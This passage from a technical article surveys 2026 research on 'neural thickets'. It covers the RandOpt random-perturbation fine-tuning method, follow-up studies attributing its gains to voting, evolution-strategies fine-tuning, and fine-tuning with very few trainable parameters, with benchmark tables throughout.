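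Without pretraining, even noise strong enough to visibly change the predictions didn't produce good continuations. After mixed pretraining, the original network often failed to identify from a short stretch which type of curve to continue, and random changes shifted its predictions towards one type or another. Gan and Isola leave open whether large language models develop thickets for the same reason.

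### Random guessing as fine-tuning

Gan and Isola turned the observation into a fine-tuning method called RandOpt:

1. Draw $N$ random changes to the pretrained weights, usually 5,000, with noise scales of 0.001, 0.002 or 0.003.
2. Score each changed model on 200 examples of the task.
3. Keep the best $K$ models, usually 50.
4. For each new question, let all $K$ models answer and return the most common answer.

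The method needs no gradients, and all the models can run in parallel. Gan and Isola compared it with PPO and GRPO, two reinforcement-learning methods that use gradients to make highly rewarded answers more likely. They also compared it with evolution strategies (ES), which repeatedly test random changes to the weights and update the weights in the direction of the better changes. Each method was allowed the same amount of training compute. The table shows accuracy for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, a model with seven billion weights.

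| Task | Original model | PPO | GRPO | ES | RandOpt, 50 votes | ES, 50 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 64.8% | 69.0% | 68.5% | 71.0% | 85.0% | 75.6% |
| GSM8K | 82.9% | 88.4% | 87.0% | 87.2% | 89.5% | 90.2% |
| MATH-500 | 60.6% | 63.1% | 63.5% | 69.9% | 73.7% | 62.0% |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad problems) | 28.7% | 28.0% | 27.9% | 33.1% | 35.4% | 44.7% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 65.9% | 67.7% | 70.8% | 72.0% | 75.1% | 72.5% |
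| ROCStories (ordering sentences) | 64.0% | 64.7% | 65.8% | 65.7% | 64.5% | 66.0% |
| USPTO (classifying reactions) | 27.2% | 40.2% | 51.0% | 45.2% | 43.0% | 46.3% |

RandOpt did better than all three methods on five of the seven tasks, but it took a vote over 50 answers to each question, while they answered once. When the ES model also took a vote over 50 answers, it did better than RandOpt on four tasks.

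Some of the improvement comes from giving answers in the required format. Gan and Isola split the GSM8K questions that the original Qwen2.5-3B missed into those where it had the right number in the wrong format and those where it had the wrong number. RandOpt gained 19.0 percentage points from the first group and 12.3 from the second, so about three fifths of its gain came from formatting. A large part of GRPO's gain also came from formatting.

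Running 50 models on every question takes a lot of compute, so Gan and Isola fine-tuned a single model on the 50 models' answers. With Qwen2.5-3B, the fine-tuned model scored 84.3% on GSM8K, compared with 79.8% for the original model and 87.1% for the vote. In *Iterative RandOpt*, a later blog post, repeated rounds of guessing, voting and fine-tuning brought OLMo-3-7B to 92.9% on GSM8K, ahead of PPO, GRPO and ES. But each round of fine-tuning moves the weights, so this result doesn't measure the density around the pretrained weights.

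### Voting can help without better models

RandOpt could succeed even if no random change improved the model, because a vote among models can be more accurate than any one of them. Suppose 50 models each give the right answer 40% of the time, and no single wrong answer comes up more than 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, the right answer gets about 20 votes and each wrong answer gets about five at most, so the vote is almost always correct.

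Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, tested this explanation. Using the original code, they confirmed that RandOpt gives large gains. They then left the weights unchanged and altered only the scores that the model gives every possible token before choosing the next one. Each of their 5,000 variants added its own fixed set of random numbers to these scores, so it always slightly favoured the same tokens. Selection and voting worked as in RandOpt. They also tried plain voting, in which the original model answers each question 50 times with some randomness.

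| Model and task | Original model | Changed weights (RandOpt) | Changed output scores | Plain voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B, Countdown | 66.6% | 91.8% | 91.6% | 92.0% |
| OLMo-3-7B, MATH-500 | 51.0% | 70.0% | 72.7% | 67.3% |
| OLMo-3-7B, USPTO | 28.6% | 42.6% | 39.8% | 36.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, Countdown | 13.7% | 53.5% | 57.1% | 56.1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Countdown | 12.5% | 33.2% | 40.4% | 24.9% |
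| Qwen2.5-1.5B, USPTO | 6.3% | 31.9% | 31.9% | 2.5% |

Changing the output scores worked about as well as changing the weights. The difference was within chance for 22 of 28 combinations of model and task, and the other six were split evenly between the two methods. Plain voting matched RandOpt in some cases, including OLMo-3-7B on Countdown, where Gan and Isola had reported only 66.8% for plain voting. On weaker models, plain voting sometimes fell far behind because many of their random answers are bad and selection filters out the worst variants.

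The last row also shows that a better score can mean little. On USPTO, a program that always names the most common reaction type gets 31.9%, the same as both selected ensembles.

Dufour and colleagues conclude that the gains don't require experts near the pretrained weights, though they don't rule out that such experts exist. They tested models with up to seven billion weights, whereas Gan and Isola measured the highest densities at 32 billion. The results also don't contradict the density measurements, for which Gan and Isola scored each changed model separately, without voting.

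### Single models

The highest of many scores is usually partly due to luck. If 5,000 models each had a true accuracy of 60% and made independent errors, the best of them would score about 73% on 200 questions. Real variants of a model make similar errors, so the effect is smaller, but Dufour and colleagues observed it for OLMo-3-7B on Countdown. The best single variant was 11 points better than the original model on the 200 questions used for selection, but only 2.4 points better on new ones. On 200 new questions, variants from the top 50 averaged 69.7%, barely above the 69.4% average for randomly chosen variants. The original model scored 67.7%, so most random changes may help slightly in this case.

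Cendra, Ezzerg and colleagues (2026), in *Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?*, ran RandOpt five times with 1,000 random changes to Qwen2.5-1.5B. On GSM8K, the best single variant averaged 66.1% on test questions, compared with 61.5% for the original model. On MATH-500, the best single variant was 5.3 points better than the original on the selection questions but 1.2 points worse on the test. Taking a vote among the best 20 variants raised test accuracy by 11 to 13 points on both tasks.

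They also tried a guided search within 64 random directions, using earlier scores to choose which change to test next. One of ten runs on Qwen2.5-3B found a single model that solved 34.5% of Countdown problems, compared with 15.5% for the original model and an average of 18.9% for RandOpt's best model. Later searches didn't find that region again, even within the same 64 directions. Much better models therefore exist at this distance from the pretrained weights, but they appear to be rare.

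Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, repeated the random search on GSM8K with 18 models. They drew 300 random weight changes at several noise scales, kept the 20 best variants and tested whether they still beat the original model on new questions. At least one variant did for 12 of the 18 models, but on average only a fifth of the selected variants did.

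Zhang, Yang and Kasneci (2026), in *Consolidating Rewarded Perturbations for LLM Post-Training*, found a more reliable way to get a single good model. They scored 500 random changes to the model's weights and combined the best into one update, favouring those that pointed in a similar direction to the average. They kept the update only if it also helped on separate examples, and could then repeat the procedure from the new weights. On Countdown, this raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 10.8% to 42.3%, while the best single change gave 10.7%. The average gain over five models and five tasks was 8.1 points.

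Their method works because the good changes have something in common. When they split the 50 best changes into two random halves, the main directions of variation in one half overlapped with those in the other more than expected by chance, in all 25 combinations of model and task. Dufour and colleagues had found that pairs of selected changes were no more similar than pairs of random ones. Both results can be true because two random directions in billions of dimensions are almost perpendicular, and a small shared part shows up only when we look at many changes together.

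### Evolution strategies

Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, were the first to fine-tune all the weights of models with billions of weights using ES. Each step scores $N$ random changes $\epsilon_i$ and moves the weights by

$$\Delta\theta = \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} Z_i\,\epsilon_i,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the step size and $Z_i$ is the number of standard deviations by which change $i$ scored above or below the average. They needed only about 30 changes per step, which might suggest that improvements are dense around the weights.

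However, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, found that ES can keep improving a model even when every change it tests makes the model worse. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on small Sudoku puzzles and on Countdown. At first, a substantial fraction of the tested changes improved the model. Partway through training, this fraction fell to about zero, but the model kept improving.

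For example, suppose that a change of the tested size lowers the score by 10 points in any direction, and that one direction also adds a point while the opposite direction subtracts one. The two changes lower the score by 9 and 11 points, so both make the model worse, but ES finds the better direction by comparing them. If the gain is proportional to the size of the step and the loss to its square, a step one twentieth as large in the better direction gains 0.05 points and loses 0.025. The model improves by 0.025 points, even though no change of the original size would help.

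The same thing happened in a small image classifier that ES trained from random weights. So the success of ES is not evidence that improvements are dense at the distance it samples. The falling fraction also shows that density depends on where the cloud is centred, since a model that has already learned a task has fewer neighbours that perform better.

Researchers disagree about how well evolution strategies (ES) work. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) found ES within three to four points of GRPO, and could not confirm Qiu and colleagues' claim that ES is far better on Countdown. *Hyper-ES* (2026) argues that plain ES is ineffective and unstable because the few random changes it tries at each step capture almost nothing of the best direction in such a large space. Smaller models seem to need more changes per step. In *Understanding Evolution Strategies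 for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a model with 0.5 billion weights got worse late in training with 8 or 16 changes per step but kept improving with 32 or 64. For larger models, 16 did nearly as well as 64.

### Fine-tuning with very few numbers

Random changes to the weights are more likely to help if only a few directions matter for a task. If an improvement required the right sign along three directions, and movement along all others was harmless, one random change in eight would help. With 100 such directions, only about one in $10^{30}$ would. Gan and Isola suggest that thickets arise partly for this reason.

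Fine-tuning experiments support the idea that few directions can be enough. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) introduces TinyLoRA, which leaves the pretrained weights fixed and adds an update controlled by a handful of trainable numbers. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) gives the formula for the update to a weight matrix $W \approx U\Sigma V^T$:

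$$\Delta W = U\Sigma\left(\sum_{i=1}^{u} v_iP_i\right)V^T.$$

The matrices $U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ come from the pretrained weights, and the $P_i$ are fixed random matrices. Training changes only the $u$ numbers $v_i$. Cendra and colleagues report that 13 trained numbers were enough for a Qwen2.5 model to reach 91% on GSM8K. TinyLoRA worked less well on small models or without reinforcement learning. Training still has to find the right values, so this result doesn't mean that random values would often work.

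Gröger and colleagues fine-tuned models by adding a fixed vector to each layer's output. The vector is the same for every input, so any differences between the model's answers to different questions must come from the pretrained network. Across 17 tasks and 18 models, this raised average accuracy from 62.0% to 74.6%. LoRA, a standard fine-tuning method, reached 74.5%, and on a model with 1.5 billion weights it trains about 200 times as many parameters.

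They also applied the method to versions of OLMo-2-7B saved during pretraining. After nine billion tokens, the added vectors already raised accuracy on text classification from 57% to 86%. On science questions, until pretraining had reached 105 billion tokens, the adapted model did no better than always giving the most common answer.
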